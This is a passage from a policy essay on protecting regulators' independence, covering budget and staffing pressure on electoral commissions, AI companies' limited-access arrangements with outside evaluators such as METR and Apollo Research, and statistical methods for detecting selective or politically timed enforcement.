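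The vote on the president's term went ahead in April 2022, with about a third of the usual number of polling stations. The Supreme Court struck down the cut, but only on June 1, seven weeks after the vote that the money was for. It held that the deputies owed fuller reasons for cutting the budget of a body that the constitution makes autonomous, and told them to decide again. It did not find that they had taken revenge. A duty to give reasons is useful because observers can check whether the same reasons applied to other agencies.

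The US Federal Trade Commission, which also enforces privacy law against technology companies, is a simpler case. In 2023 House Republicans, who accused it of overreach, proposed cutting its budget by 12 per cent, from $430 million to about $377 million. The final law for 2024 gave it $425.7 million, a cut of 1 per cent. The Consumer Product Safety Commission also lost about 1 per cent, while the Federal Communications Commission's budget stayed the same. Two comparison agencies are too few for a firm conclusion, but the final budget gives little sign of retaliation. The proposed cut may still have made the agency more cautious during the months of negotiation.

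### Staff

Rules on pay and hiring can hurt a technical regulator more than a cut to its total budget. In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy expect the scarcest resource, after access to advanced models, to be people who can test them, since these people increasingly work for private companies. If a ministry holds the imagined regulator to ordinary civil service pay, its best engineers may leave. The regulator would then have to rely more on the companies' own test results, so the politicians' decision on pay would also make it less independent of industry.

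Legislators can also abolish posts. A 2023 reform in Mexico would have eliminated about 85 per cent of the electoral institute's career service, by the institute's own estimate, while leaving its councillors in their seats. The government said the reform would save billions of pesos. The Supreme Court struck it down that year because Congress had broken its own procedures in passing it.

Vacancies and departures are fairly easy to count and can be compared with those at peer agencies in the same way. If engineers are leaving every public body at the same rate, company salaries are probably the cause, but if they are leaving only the AI regulator, it is worth asking them why.

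### Ministerial direction in the UK

The Elections Act 2022 lets British ministers issue a "strategy and policy statement" to the Electoral Commission, which gives them a way to influence it without changing its budget or members. The statement sets out the government's priorities for elections and the commission's role in pursuing them. The commission must have regard to the statement and report every year on what it has done in response.

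A duty to have regard is weaker than an order, because the commission can consider the statement and decide not to follow it, though it may then have to defend that choice in court. The commission told Parliament that the statement could lead to more legal challenges and damage confidence in its impartiality.

The Conservative ministers who introduced the power cited accountability to Parliament. They also said that some MPs had lost confidence in the commission, and that governments commonly set a policy framework for independent regulators. Conservatives had objected to the commission's investigation of their party's conduct in the 2015 election. Their complaints of unfairness may have been sincere, but a party under investigation also has a reason to want more control over the investigator.

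The think tank Policy Exchange defended the power, arguing that only ministers answer to Parliament and voters for a public body's broad direction. But it also found that ministers have explicit powers of this kind over relatively few public bodies, which undermines the claim that the arrangement was common. The accountability argument is also much stronger for a body that carries out government policy than for one that polices the governing party. An AI regulator would fall somewhere in between, because a government can reasonably decide how much risk the country should accept from AI but may also have friends and enemies among the companies.

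Because of opposition in the House of Lords, the statement cannot refer to investigations or enforcement against a particular person. This is an important safeguard, but general priorities can still favour one side. Spotlight on Corruption imagines a government that makes free speech an absolute priority and uses it to limit the regulation of party funding. A statement that made open-source development an AI regulator's first priority would help some companies more than others without naming any.

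Spotlight on Corruption also blames the power for a fall in V-Dem's rating of the commission's autonomy. On V-Dem's scale from 0 to 4, the UK dropped from 3.74 in 2020 to 3.12 in 2024, and its rank fell from 15th to 49th. Scores for Canada, Australia and New Zealand remained stable, so a general change in how experts score countries probably doesn't explain the UK's fall.

The UK's fall in the rankings only partly matches the timing of the power. The UK fell to 30th in 2021, the year ministers announced the power, and to 52nd in 2023. But the first statement did not go to Parliament for approval until early 2024, so the experts were not reacting to the power's use. They may have been reacting to the power itself, or to wider hostility toward the commission, which some Conservatives wanted to abolish in 2020. The ranks also exaggerate the drop. Croatia, Nepal and Ghana all scored within 0.03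 of the UK in 2024, so a tiny change in score can move a country several places. The ratings are decent evidence that experts thought the commission had become easier to influence, but they do not identify any decision that changed.

In opposition, Labour voted against the Conservative statement. In July 2025, a year after taking office, it said it would keep the power and issue its own statement. In February 2026, *The Government's Electoral Reform Proposals* (Stanford, 2026) listed repeal among the opportunities that Labour's elections bill had missed. According to *Big win as government commits to restoring independence of Electoral Commission* (Wright, 2026), the communities secretary, Steve Reed, announced a week later, on March 2, that the government would repeal the power in full to maintain confidence in the commission's operational independence.

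The repeal is not yet law. It depends on Clause 78 of the Representation of the People Bill, and Baroness Finn, a Conservative peer, has given notice that she will oppose that clause (Unlock Democracy, *Electoral Commission Independence in the House of Lords*). The bill was still at committee stage in the Lords in late November 2026 (Picton and Hawley, *Loose ends*, 2026).

In February 2025, US President Trump broadened his power of direction with an executive order that placed independent agencies, including the Federal Election Commission, under presidential control. Spotlight on Corruption reports that a Democratic legal challenge failed because there was not yet concrete evidence that the commission's independence had suffered in practice. That standard is hard to meet in time, since officials may follow a president's known wishes without being told to.

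### When the industry pays

Credit rating agencies, which rate how likely borrowers are to repay their bonds, are the usual example of the risks of industry funding. Investors once paid for the ratings, but since the 1970s the borrowers that issue the bonds have generally paid. Under this issuer-pays model, a borrower that dislikes an agency's ratings can take its business to another agency.

Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, tested whether a rating agency's ratings depend on who pays it. Moody's began charging issuers in 1970, while Standard & Poor's charged investors until 1974. While only Moody's charged issuers, Standard & Poor's gave the same bonds lower ratings than Moody's did. After Standard & Poor's switched, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. The increase occurred only for bonds where the conflict of interest was greater,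 such as those likely to bring in higher fees. This is better evidence than the many failed ratings of 2008, which could also have resulted from bad models of the housing market.

Nguyen and colleagues consider issuer-pays credit ratings the closest analogy to AI companies funding their own evaluators. They raise this as a concern about a proposed industry-funded AI body in the United States. The analogy is strongest when companies can choose their evaluator, and weaker under a compulsory levy, where the law sets the amount and companies cannot switch to a more lenient regulator.

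A levy can also protect a regulator from politicians. Britain's Financial Services Authority got its money from the firms it regulated, so ministers had no annual grant to cut. The Authority regulated lightly before the 2008 crisis, but ministers at the time also favoured light regulation, so the levy may have had little influence on its approach.

This protection disappears if politicians still control spending. The US Federal Trade Commission collects large fees from companies that want to merge, but Congress decides how much the agency may spend each year. A levy on AI companies would also have very few payers. Suppose five companies fund the imagined regulator's £30 million budget and the largest pays half. If that company threatens to leave the country, the regulator could lose £15 million. A financial regulator with thousands of payers depends much less on any one of them.

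### Access to unreleased models

For outside evaluators of AI, access can matter more than money. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, relies on donations, although AI companies have given it free use of their models. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, accepts no payment from OpenAI for its current work there. Neither depends on the companies for income, but both need a developer's permission to test an unreleased model. Access therefore gives developers influence much like a budget does, because they grant it for a limited time and purpose, and an evaluator who wants it again has a reason to stay on good terms.

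In October 2026 Anthropic admitted six METR staff to its offices. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes their access as "employee-like". On November 16 OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Transluce, the evaluation group Apollo Research and the interpretability company Goodfire. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also provides for disclosure periods, so publication may have to wait. The terms of three of the arrangements differ:

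| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Access** | Six people, employee-like | Six people for four months, within an agreed scope | Six weeks, a handful of models |
| **Publication** | Anthropic has no veto | Two reports | One report, with no results on internal-only models |
| **What the company can redact** | Non-public information | Confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
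| **What the evaluator can disclose about the limits** | Whether there were redactions, and whether findings depended on them | How redactions affected its conclusions | Which access requests OpenAI refused, and how restrictions affected its conclusions |

Redaction can be extensive even when the company has no veto. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, though METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk. Anthropic said the removed information was confidential and could speed up other AI developers. This is plausible, since the assessment was about how fast AI was accelerating the company's own research. But readers cannot tell whether a removed detail was commercially valuable or embarrassing, so they have to trust METR's account of what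 it saw.

Redaction was much less of a problem in METR's earlier pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the report. The pilot covered a different subject, the risk from misaligned AI agents, so the comparison does not show that Anthropic had become more secretive.

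OpenAI's terms have drawn criticism because its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised employee-like access in September. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves which Transluce staff may take part and decides on any request for more access. Disputes can be escalated to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the unredacted report.

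NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes a safety researcher complaining that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal messages. Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee OpenAI has not approved in advance. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such arrangements, that it expects to deepen them, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees.

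*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's explanation that it cannot publish what it learns from employees, even in approved conversations, unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This helps keep rumours out of the reports, but it also gives OpenAI some control over what may be the most candid evidence. Apollo can reveal that OpenAI refused to confirm something, which gives OpenAI a reason not to refuse.

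Mowshowitz is glad that OpenAI voluntarily let in credible assessors, but considers the terms a retreat from Altman's promise. He also thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work, since its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. According to a news report he cites, OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and Goodfire turned it down. A possible sale can influence an evaluator just as a possible job influences a regulator, although Goodfire's refusal is some evidence of independence.

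A company can also narrow access after announcing it, much as a treasury can withhold money that parliament has approved. In early December, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI was treating the whole assessment as covering "one part of one model's training" (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*). OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. Researchers at Nightingale, another safety group, warned that the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding (EconoTimes, 2026, *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*). Outsiders could judge who is right if the two sides published the scope they agreed in November.

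Electoral commissions usually have a legal right to the information they need, though the right can be too narrow. Jeffrey supports an amendment that would let the UK commission demand any relevant information, not just figures on income and spending, before it opens a formal investigation. A party that refused a lawful demand would be breaking the law, but a voluntary agreement may allow an AI company to refuse an evaluator's request.

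The test for retaliatory cuts can be adapted to access. If a company reduces an evaluator's access after a critical report, an observer should check whether the company's other outside evaluators lost access too. OpenAI has only four, which is too few for a statistically reliable comparison. A dated list of what each evaluator requested and what the company refused, like the one Transluce plans to publish, would be more informative.

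## Detecting selective enforcement by comparing like cases

Control over a regulator's appointments, budget or access matters mainly because it can change which companies the regulator acts against. Such selective enforcement is hard to prove because outsiders usually see the cases a regulator brings but not the violations it ignores.

Suppose the imagined AI regulator has publicly taken ten enforcement actions, eight against companies that criticise the government and two against companies close to it. Those counts could result from equal or unequal treatment, depending on how many violations each group committed. If the critics committed 80 violations and the friendly companies 20, the regulator acted on 10 per cent of each group's violations. If each group committed 50, it acted on 16 per cent of the critics' violations and 4 per cent of the friendly companies'.

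Researchers who study prosecutors have the same selection problem. They have data on the cases prosecutors chose, but not on the cases they chose from, according to the political science blog Good Authority. Global Anticorruption Blog's *Political Bias in U.S. Anticorruption Enforcement* points out that proof that the targets broke the law does not solve this problem, because politics may still explain why prosecutors picked them.

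There are several partial ways around the problem. All of them rely on assumptions about violations that nobody has counted.

### Comparing conviction rates

One approach is to follow the same place over time and check whether enforcement changes when its political position changes. US Attorneys, the chief federal prosecutors in the 94 judicial districts, are political appointees whom the president can dismiss at will. Davis and White (2019), in *Is justice blind?*, used counts of federal corruption convictions in all 50 states from 1976 to 2015 to test whether a state had fewer convictions when its governor belonged to the same party as the president who had appointed its US Attorneys.

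It did, by 8.72 per cent. They compared each state with itself, so lasting differences between states cannot explain the result, and they also adjusted for nationwide changes in each year. The estimate rose to 12 per cent when they left out the first three years of a party's hold on the White House. This makes sense if appointees are responsible, since a new president's US Attorneys take almost a year and a half on average to arrive.

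The average state had about 16 convictions a year, so the effect amounts to one or two missing convictions, too few to detect by looking at one state for a few years. A single state can also be misleading. Colorado had 2.60 convictions per million people in years when the governor and president were from different parties, four times the 0.65 when they were from the same party (with a two-year lag). Davis and White treat this gap as only suggestive, and the national estimate is far smaller.

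An innocent explanation for the fall in corruption convictions could be that presidents send fewer prosecutors to friendly states, which would reduce convictions of every kind. Davis and White checked this with a placebo test, which looks for an effect where the theory predicts none, and found no significant link between the governor's party and the total number of federal criminal convictions. The fall was therefore specific to corruption cases, where prosecutors have the most to gain politically.

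The placebo test is convincing about staffing, but other doubts remain. The data do not identify the defendants' parties, so the gap could come from protecting allies, pursuing opponents or both. Having an allied governor made a detectable difference, but allied control of the state legislature or of most of the state's seats in Congress did not. Davis and White suggest that governors are more valuable allies, which is plausible, but they offer this explanation after seeing the result.

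The estimated fall was about 11 per cent under Republican presidents and 7 per cent under Democratic ones. Only the Republican figure was statistically significant, but the difference between the two was not significant in the main analysis, so the results do not establish that only one party does this.

A similar study of an AI regulator would follow the same companies through several changes of government and check whether enforcement against each one rose when its opponents took office. The regulator's routine decisions, such as approving minor updates, could serve as the placebo. But Davis and White had almost 2,000 observations, and an AI regulator will not have nearly that many for decades.

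### Comparing how cases turn out

An outcome test compares how cases against two groups turn out, so it does not require a count of violations. It assumes that a biased enforcer brings weaker cases against the group it disfavours.

Gordon (2009), in *Assessing Partisan Bias in Federal Public Corruption Prosecutions*, worked this out as a formal model. Officials decide how corrupt to be, investigators refer some of them to a prosecutor, and the prosecutor decides which cases to bring. The prosecutor brings a case if

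c + b > k

where *c* is how serious the corruption is, *b* is any extra political benefit from prosecuting this person, and *k* is the cost of the case in time and staff. Suppose *k* is 10, and *b* is 3 for an opponent and 0 for an ally. The prosecutor will then pursue allies only when the seriousness exceeds 10, but opponents whenever it exceeds 7. The opponents' cases between 7 and 10 are minor ones that the prosecutor would have dropped against an ally. They pull down the average, so opponents who end up in court should receive *lighter* sentences than allies.

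Gordon tested this on prosecutions of state and local corruption in the later years of two administrations. He matched court records with news articles and made phone calls to identify the defendants, and linked 184 of them to a party, fewer than half of the total. Gordon found these average prison sentences:

| | Republican defendants | Democratic defendants | Republican minus Democratic |
|---|---|---|---|
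| **Under Bush, 2004–2006** | 28.4 months | 20.1 months | +8.3 |
| **Under Clinton, 1998–2000** | 12.4 months | 18.9 months | −6.5 |

Under both presidents, the opposing party's defendants got the lighter sentences, as the model predicts.

Either row alone could mislead. If Republicans' corruption cases were typically more serious, Republicans would get longer sentences under Bush even from a neutral prosecutor. But they would then get longer sentences under Clinton too. Gordon therefore subtracted one gap from the other:

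8.3 − (−6.5) = 14.8 months

If the underlying difference between the parties' cases stayed the same, it cancels out, and what remains is the combined bias of the two administrations. The calculation cannot divide the 14.8 months between them. Gordon reports other evidence that the simple comparison understates the bias under Bush and overstates it under Clinton, which is what one would expect if the Democrats' cases were typically the more serious ones. (Davis and White describe his study as finding more bias under Democrats, which is hard to reconcile with this.)

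The evidence is moderately strong. Without any bias, a combined gap this large in the predicted direction would occur about 6 per cent of the time. For public employees the gap was 30 months, which would occur about 1 per cent of the time without bias, but that comparison includes only eight Republicans under Bush and 14 under Clinton. Private citizens showed no such pattern in the simple comparison. After adjusting for other differences between defendants, the estimated gap for all those with a party affiliation was between about 16 and 33 months, depending on the method. Nyhan and Rehavi's *Tipping the Scales* (2015) found no measurable difference in conviction rates by party, which suggests a competing explanation for the sentence gaps.

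The same data show why simple counts are a poor guide. Democrats outnumbered Republicans among the defendants by 49 to 28 even under Clinton, a Democrat, so the 84 to 23 margin under Bush is not enough to show persecution. According to Davis and White, Gordon speculated that Democrats are concentrated in cities, where officials may have more opportunities for corruption.

Outcome tests also fail when a prosecutor protects allies completely, because no cases against them reach court and there is nothing to compare. Davis and White make the related point that the cases prosecutors do bring against allies may be so egregious that the prosecutors had little choice. This is partly why Davis and White used total convictions.

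### When the outcome test gives the wrong answer

Even a fair regulator can fail an outcome test. Suppose the imagined AI regulator brings every case with at least a 50 per cent chance of success in court, whoever the target is. Of the cases it brings against companies close to the government (group A), half have a 60 per cent chance of success and half have a 90 per cent chance. All of the cases it brings against critics (group B) have a 60 per cent chance.

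The regulator will win 75 per cent of its cases against group A and 60 per cent against group B, even though it applied the same threshold to everyone. The win rates differ only because group A contains some flagrant offenders. An observer using the outcome test would wrongly conclude that the regulator brings weaker cases against critics because it is biased against them.

The outcome test can also miss real bias. Suppose half the possible cases against critics now have a 60 per cent chance of success and half have a 90 per cent chance, while for friendly companies the chances are 60 and 75 per cent, again split evenly. The regulator still uses a 50 per cent threshold for critics but a 70 per cent threshold for friendly companies. It therefore brings all the cases against critics, but only the 75 per cent cases against friendly companies. Its success rate is 75 per cent against both groups,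 so the test detects no bias.

An outcome test measures the average case, but bias affects the *weakest* case a regulator is willing to bring. Economists call this problem inframarginality. Gordon's comparison of two administrations addresses it to the extent that the mix of cases in each party stayed the same, but the samples are several years apart and the mix could have changed. Prosecutors also influence sentences through plea bargains, so they can hide the weakness of cases against opponents by pushing for harsher sentences.

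The threshold is easier to find from inside the regulator. If staff write down their estimate of a case's chances of success before the leadership decides whether to bring it, an auditor can later compare the weakest cases the regulator brought against each group and the strongest ones it dropped. The auditor can also count how often the leadership overruled staff in each direction. Staff may be biased too, but they would make their estimates before knowing what the leadership wanted.

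### Close elections

Researchers can also control for unseen differences between targets by comparing people who are alike except for their political power. Luck largely decides very close elections, so narrow winners and narrow losers should be similar in other respects, including how guilty they are.

Sigstad and Lambais (2023), in *Judicial subversion*, used this idea to study Brazilian mayoral candidates charged with misconduct. Courts were 65 per cent less likely to convict candidates who narrowly won than those who narrowly lost. If courts convicted 40 per cent of the losers, they would convict 14 per cent of the winners.

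The cases in the study began before the election, according to the 2019 version of *Judicial Subversion*, so prosecutors couldn't have chosen whom to charge based on the result. This mostly removes the selection problem. The study measures what happened to these cases once one candidate gained power and the other did not.

Mayors play no direct role in Brazilian judges' careers, so the judges were well protected by the usual formal standards. The effect came mainly from districts with few judges and from judges with less stable careers. Sigstad and Lambais found only small differences between the winners' and losers' lawyers, which makes better legal representation an unlikely explanation. They report evidence that the influence worked through party networks. Judges who depended more on the court administration for their careers were more affected by the election result, and judges who convicted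 mayors were more likely to get later promotions through seniority than through merit, where other people's opinions of the judge can matter more.

This is probably the most convincing of these designs, but it applies only to close races and cannot show whether the courts were lenient to winners, harsh to losers, or both.

AI companies do not run for office, so the nearest equivalent to a close race might be a government contract that two developers almost tied for, or a close national election in which some companies had backed the winner and others the loser. If the regulator already had open cases against companies on both sides, an observer could compare how those cases proceeded afterwards. There would seldom be more than two or three such cases, which is enough for a useful case study but too few for a statistical test.

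### Counting complaints that led nowhere

None of these methods directly measures failures to act. A regulator may ignore a violation, leave a complaint unresolved, or be unable to decide, as when the US Federal Election Commission deadlocks on a vote. Complaints are useful because they record at least some of the ignored violations.

India's Election Commission enforces a Model Code of Conduct, a set of campaign rules that mostly lack direct legal force. During the 2024 general election, critics accused it of being lenient towards the ruling Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP) of Prime Minister Narendra Modi. One month into the campaign, the commission replied in the Election Commission of India's *ECI states position on enforcement of MCC during first month* (2024) that it had treated all parties "at par", and published these figures:

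| Party that complained | Complaints | Commission took action | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| BJP | 51 | 38 | 75% |
| Congress, the largest opposition party | 59 | 51 | 86% |
| Other parties | 90 | 80 | 89% |

These figures group complaints by the party that filed them, but the accusation was about the parties that broke the rules. They are also a kind of outcome test, with the same weakness. The ruling BJP had the lowest rate, which could mean that the commission was stricter with its complaints or that the complaints were weaker.

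"Action" can mean many things. It included telling local authorities to remove posters, but also a police case against a BJP minister and an order to stop a government WhatsApp message that promoted its achievements. In the Election Commission of India's *Commission's second Suo motu report on two month's enforcement of MCC* (2024), the wording became "action has been taken (or matter disposed)", which could cover complaints that the commission rejected. A commission can also close most of its complaints while the most important ones are still pending. By the time of this report, the commission had dealt with 400 of about 425 complaints (94 per cent), but those still pending included complaints by the BJP and Congress against each other about divisive statements by their top campaigners.

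Critics instead counted the commission's notices and orders by target. The Wire's *Unequal Watch*, an article first published by the news site Sabrang, found 16 on the commission's website from November 2023 to May 2024. Six were against Congress or its leaders and three against the BJP. The article calls the commission "clearly partisan", but concedes that the BJP may have committed fewer violations.

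The count by itself is weak evidence. If each of the nine had been equally likely to go to either party, Congress would have received six or more about a quarter of the time. More persuasively, the article quotes more than a dozen campaign speeches by Modi and other BJP leaders, many of them attacks on Muslims or appeals to religion, and finds that the commission issued a notice about only one, a speech by Modi on April 21. However, it lists no speeches by opposition leaders that the commission ignored. Showing selective enforcement would require collecting speeches from all parties, having readers who do not know the speaker's party judge whether each one broke the code, and checking which ones led to notices.

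Modi's critics also disagree about the number of complaints against him. The Quint, an Indian news site, counted at least 27 from opposition parties since 2019 and found no concrete action on any. Mathew, writing for a newspaper with links to Congress, counted 22 from that party alone between 2019 and 2023, with action on five (*Congress lodges 7 complaints with EC against PM Modi between 2022-23*). The two probably define "action" differently. Neither figure is informative without equivalent figures for other party leaders.

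A public register of violations would make these comparisons easier. In 2009 the commission told election officials to keep a register of violations by party and said it should be public, but according to Factly, an Indian data journalism site, no such public database exists. The register would omit violations that officials overlooked, but it would let outsiders compare the violations officials noticed with the ones they acted on.

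Some violations have no like case to compare them with. S. Y. Quraishi, a former chief election commissioner, objected to an address that Modi gave on the public broadcaster while the code was in force, because other politicians could not do the same (Outlook India's *Broadcasting Without Rules*). Only a prime minister can give such an address, so the best comparison is with earlier prime ministers. An AI regulator would have the same difficulty with the only company that supplies a model to the army.

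Complaints about AI companies would need similar care. A rival with a large legal department can file 50 complaints while a small developer files none. An observer should record who complained, about whom, how serious the matter was and what the regulator did. Rejected complaints should be counted separately from those that led to action. Random inspections give a better estimate of how often each company breaks the rules, because neither the regulator nor a rival chooses the target.

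### Too few companies

Statistical tests need many cases, and advanced AI has very few companies. Suppose a regulator oversees six equally compliant companies, of which four have criticised the government. Each enforcement action hits one of the six at random, and the same company can be hit again. The chance that any one action hits a critic is 4/6, so the chance that three actions all hit critics is

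(4/6)³ ≈ 0.30

Even if the regulator were unbiased, there would be a 30 per cent chance that a newspaper could truthfully report that it has *only ever* acted against the government's critics. The chance of seven such actions in a row would be 5.9 per cent. It would fall below the conventional 5 per cent threshold only at eight, to 3.9 per cent.

If the regulator never acts against the same company twice, no result can meet that threshold. Even if it acted against all four critics and neither of the other two companies, random choice would produce the same result one time in 15, or 6.7 per cent of the time.

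The calculation depends heavily on how many companies are critics. If only two of the six were critics, the probability of three actions in a row against critics would be 3.7 per cent. An observer should therefore decide who counts as a critic before looking at the regulator's actions. This also avoids confusing cause and effect, since a company may start criticising the government because the regulator acted against it.

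Equal compliance is also a strong assumption. If the critics broke the rules twice as often as the others, each action would have an 80 per cent chance of being against a critic, and three in a row would occur about half the time. The probability would fall below 5 per cent only with 14 in a row. The actions also need to be separate decisions, because three penalties from one investigation are closer to one observation than to three.

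A biased regulator can easily pass the test too, so a result that is not statistically significant is poor evidence of fairness. If each action has a 90 per cent chance of being aimed at a critic, all eight will hit critics only 43 per cent of the time. The other 57 per cent of the time, at least one will hit a friendly company, which the regulator can cite in its defence.

Observers can get more data by also comparing decisions other than formal penalties across companies, such as requests for information, conditions on releases and refusals to meet. A regulator might make hundreds of these decisions in a year. But they are not all independent observations, because one investigation can produce a hundred requests to the same company.

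With so few companies, it is often better to compare two cases closely. The observer should take the criteria for a "like" case from the regulator's own rules and write them down before looking at the outcomes. These criteria might include a model's test results, its safeguards and whether the public can download it. A company's record of past violations is a risky criterion because a regulator that has inspected its critics more often will have found more violations among them. Matching companies on this record would treat the earlier bias as a legitimate difference.

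### Motives and procedure

When there are few cases, evidence about how officials reached a decision can be more useful than another count. In 2007, the Bush administration was accused of dismissing eight US Attorneys for failing to pursue corruption investigations against prominent Democrats. Eight dismissals are far too few for a statistical test, but an official's written reason for even one of them could reveal a motive that conviction rates can't show.

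A message from the person who made the decision, written beforehand and mentioning the company's criticism, is strong evidence of motive. A hostile post by a politician with no role in the decision is much weaker evidence, although it may have influenced officials who wanted to please that politician. As with dismissals and budget cuts, an observer should also check the official reason against similar cases. If a regulator held back one model for poor cybersecurity, it should have held back others with the same weakness.

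Departures from normal procedure are also informative. These include skipping a usual step, overruling staff without a written reason, having an unusually senior official take over the file, or changing the stated reason after someone challenges it.

The Indian notices illustrate how much this kind of evidence can show. In November 2023, the election commission sent a notice directly to Rahul Gandhi, a Congress leader, about one of his speeches. On April 25, 2024, it issued notices about speeches by Gandhi and Prime Minister Narendra Modi, as JURIST's *India election commission issues notice to two largest political parties* (2024) reported, but addressed them to the presidents of their parties. The Quint noted that the notice to the BJP, Modi's party, did not name him.

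The commission explained that it had adopted a new approach on March 1, seven weeks before Modi's speech, to make parties more accountable for their campaigners. It therefore did not invent the change in response to the speech. But it still sent notices to individual politicians after March 1, including two from Congress, one from the BJP and one from the Aam Aadmi Party. It had reserved the right to decide case by case, and did not explain what made these cases different. The obvious difference is seniority, since Gandhi was spared as well as Modi. The evidence shows that the commission had a lot of discretion and used it to treat the most powerful politicians more gently, but not that it favoured one party.

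Qualitative evidence can also be combined with counts. Suppose an observer initially thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the imagined regulator acts only against critics, and an 80 per cent chance that it is neutral. Three actions then all hit critics. This outcome was certain if the regulator is biased and had a 30 per cent chance if it is neutral, so the probability of bias rises to about 45 per cent. The observer then learns that the director skipped the usual staff review in one of the cases. If a skipped review is three times as likely under a biased regulator, the probability of bias rises to about 71 per cent.

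The 20 per cent and the factor of three are both judgements. A supporter of the government would choose lower numbers than a critic, and writing the numbers down shows where they disagree. The factor should be close to one for a new regulator with no settled procedure to depart from, as most AI oversight bodies will be in their first years. If the procedure is secret, outsiders will not know that anyone departed from it. Finding no statement of a political motive means little, because officials who want to punish a critic have good reason not to put their motive in writing.

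## What the timing of enforcement reveals

A regulator can apply the same rules to every company, bring only sound cases, and still favour one side by choosing when to act. Suppose the imagined AI regulator has good evidence against two companies, one a critic and the other friendly. It announces the critic's penalty a week before the critic launches a new model, but announces the friendly company's penalty a month after that company's launch, when most of its customers have signed up. Both penalties would survive in court, and neither a count of actions nor an outcome test would detect the favouritism.

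Timing is the least visible form of discretion because outsiders seldom know when a case was ready. Nyhan and Rehavi argue in *Tipping the Scales* that this makes timing attractive to prosecutors who want to please their party without damaging their professional reputation. A weak case against an opponent may collapse in court, and if a prosecutor drops a strong case against an ally, investigators may leak it or take it to state prosecutors. Timing is safer because pending cases are confidential and a busy office can always find a reason to file one now or in three months.

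### Corruption charges before and after elections

In the 2018 version of their study, Nyhan and Rehavi tested this on federal charges of state and local corruption from February 1993 to December 2008, under Presidents Clinton and George W. Bush. Using Justice Department records, court files and news coverage, they linked 489 defendants to a party. Of these, 314 were linked only through someone else, such as a boss, relative or co-defendant. Here, "allies" are defendants linked to the president's party, and "opponents" are those linked to the other party.

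Election Day makes a good dividing line because the political value of a charge drops right after the vote, while most other influences on filing change gradually. The number of cases ready to file should be about the same in late October and mid-November. If charges against opponents fall suddenly after the election but charges against allies do not, politics is a likely reason.

Prosecutors charged 250 of the defendants within 24 weeks of an election. They charged 70 per cent of the opponents before the election, compared with 55 per cent of the allies. A gap this large would arise by chance less than 5 per cent of the time. Nyhan and Rehavi also estimated that the share of opponents among these defendants fell suddenly at Election Day, by about 50 percentage points. The margin of error runs from 8 to 92 points, so the evidence for a drop is decent, but its size is very uncertain.

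Prosecutors also moved faster against opponents. The median time from receiving a case to filing charges was 15 weeks for opponents and 45 weeks for allies. That could mean they rushed the opponents' cases, took extra care with the allies' cases, or had different kinds of case for each group. The change around elections is more informative. Prosecutors filed faster against the opponents they charged before an election than against those they charged afterwards, and there was no such change for allies. They charged 24 opponents and 17 allies on the day they received the case. They charged 20 of those opponents before the election, but only four of those allies.

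Nyhan and Rehavi ran two placebo tests and repeated their analysis on a smaller sample:

- **Defendants with no known party.** Charges against them did not drop significantly after elections, so prosecutors were not just clearing their desks before November.
- **Years without an election.** In states that vote only in even-numbered years, charges against opponents did not drop after the first Tuesday of November in odd-numbered years. This makes a seasonal explanation less likely, although the estimate is imprecise.
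- **Recently referred cases.** Investigators, rather than prosecutors, might have saved up cases against opponents for the campaign. After leaving out cases that reached prosecutors within 12 weeks of an election, the estimates stayed about the same size, but several were no longer statistically significant in the smaller sample.

Crimes connected to the election itself cannot explain the pattern either, since prosecutors charged only three of the 250 defendants under election-crime laws.

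The prosecutors may have had career reasons to time charges this way. Nyhan and Rehavi identified prosecutors whose cases against opponents were more concentrated in the weeks before an election than their cases against allies, and compared their promotions with those of other prosecutors.

| Cases filed before elections leaned towards | Assistant US Attorneys who became US Attorneys | US Attorneys who became federal judges |
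|---|---|---|
| Opponents | 10 of 94 (10.6%) | 6 of 37 (16.2%) |
| Neither party, or no such cases | 26 of 528 (4.9%) | 8 of 156 (5.1%) |
| Allies | 2 of 64 (3.1%) | 1 of 27 (3.7%) |

The bottom row contains only three promotions, so one or two more would change the comparison a lot. The differences between the top and bottom rows also just miss the usual 5 per cent threshold for significance. Nyhan and Rehavi do not claim that the timing caused the promotions. Prosecutors with political ambitions might both time cases differently and seek higher office more often. But a prosecutor who noticed the pattern would have a reason to follow it, even without pressure from a politician.

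### Were the cases against opponents weaker?

Gordon took opponents' lighter sentences as a sign that prosecutors had brought weaker cases against them. Nyhan and Rehavi found a similar gap, of nine or ten months, in sentences before 2005, but attributed it to what prosecutors did after filing charges.

The charges were about equally serious, with the most serious charge carrying an average maximum sentence of 164 months for opponents and 159 for allies. But prosecutors were about 15 percentage points more likely to recommend a sentence below the official guidelines for an opponent, and allies were less likely to accept a plea deal. Nyhan and Rehavi suggest that prosecutors feared appearing to favour their own party. If so, the longer sentences for allies came from excessive caution and are not evidence of how strong the cases were.

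The Supreme Court's 2005 decision in *United States v. Booker* made the federal sentencing guidelines advisory. Before then, judges generally had to follow them, which gave prosecutors a lot of influence over sentences. The gap in sentence length disappeared after the decision. If the allies' crimes really had been worse, judges should have kept giving them longer sentences even when they had more freedom.

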